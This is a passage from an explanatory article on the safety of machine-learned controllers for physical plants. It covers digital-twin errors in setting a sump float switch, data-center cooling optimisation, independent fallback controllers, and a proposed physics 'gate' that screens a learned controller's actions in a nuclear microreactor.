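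| Float switch set at | Result in the altered twin | Result in the real sump |
|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | Level stops rising at 4 metres | Level peaks at about 5.4 metres |
| 4 metres | Level stops rising at 4 metres | Overflows after about 21 minutes |

An engineer who used the twin to choose the float switch's height could reasonably pick four metres to avoid unnecessary pump starts. At that height, the town would flood even if the switch worked as designed.

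*LC-Opt*'s deployment plan could have this problem, because operators would develop the safety limits in the same twin they use to train the policy. Testing the limits there wouldn't help. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports no violations of its safety limits in a search for better cooling settings. But the search excluded any action that a model fitted to plant data predicted would violate them, so this result doesn't measure how often the real plant would violate the limits.

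Luo and colleagues' system had a similar weakness, although it didn't use a simulator. Their software could guarantee limits on actions, such as the lowest allowed temperature setting, because it controlled those directly. For limits on later measurements, it relied on predictions from the same neural networks that predicted energy use. Early versions of these networks matched the old data well, but their predictions changed little with the controller's actions, because the old rules had seldom varied those actions. The automatic return to Trane's rules was a separate safeguard, because it could respond when the plant actually broke a limit.

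A fallback is independent of the twin only if its settings and the monitor's switching point come from other evidence, such as pump flows measured on site. A controller that has run the plant for years is a good candidate, provided the learned controller doesn't hand over in conditions the older one never faced. The monitor also needs its own sensor, because a stuck level gauge would otherwise mislead both controllers. If all the software runs on one computer, a crash or an intruder could disable the fallback along with the learned controller, so the fallback needs its own computer, power supply and connection to the pumps.

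### A microreactor with a physics gate

Grosvenor and colleagues propose a more elaborate version of this arrangement for a small, transportable nuclear reactor that would run itself for long stretches while a person supervised remotely. The reactor's power depends on rotating drums around the core, which reflect neutrons on one side and absorb them on the other.

In the proposed design, a learned model suggests how to turn the drums. The software compares the model's predictions with live measurements and demotes its suggestions if the difference is too large. A *gate* then uses physics equations to simulate about 100 variations of the proposed action, and blocks the action if it would break a hard limit, such as the maximum fuel temperature. The learned model can't override the gate. If the reactor leaves its safe range, a conventional protection system takes over and alerts the supervisor.

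The safety argument depends on this gate, and Grosvenor and colleagues don't accept the learned controller's average accuracy as a substitute. They cite a reliability study that found nobody can reliably quantify the probability of a systematic software fault. Their position makes sense for rare hazards, since a controller could be right 99.9% of the time and wrong in the one situation that damages the core. But they describe the gate as a research target and have no measured results for it. Their working prototype controls a simplified model of the reactor.

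The gate is also not fully independent of the training twin, because the plan is to use the same detailed simulations to produce training data for the learned models and to establish the gate's simplified equations and error bounds. If those simulations overestimated how much a drum movement reduces the reactor's power, the controller could learn to turn the drums too little, and the gate could approve those movements. If an action passed in 100 independent random variations, the 3/n rule would suggest that fewer than about 3% of such variations fail, but it wouldn't account for an error common to all of them.

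Comparisons with real reactors provide some protection. For one test reactor, the neutron simulation matched the measured *criticality*, which shows whether a chain reaction can sustain itself, to within about 0.06%. The published comparisons cover criticality and radiation dose, but a controller also depends on how quickly power and temperature change after a drum moves. Engineers could check this by turning a drum slightly on the real reactor at low power and measuring the response.
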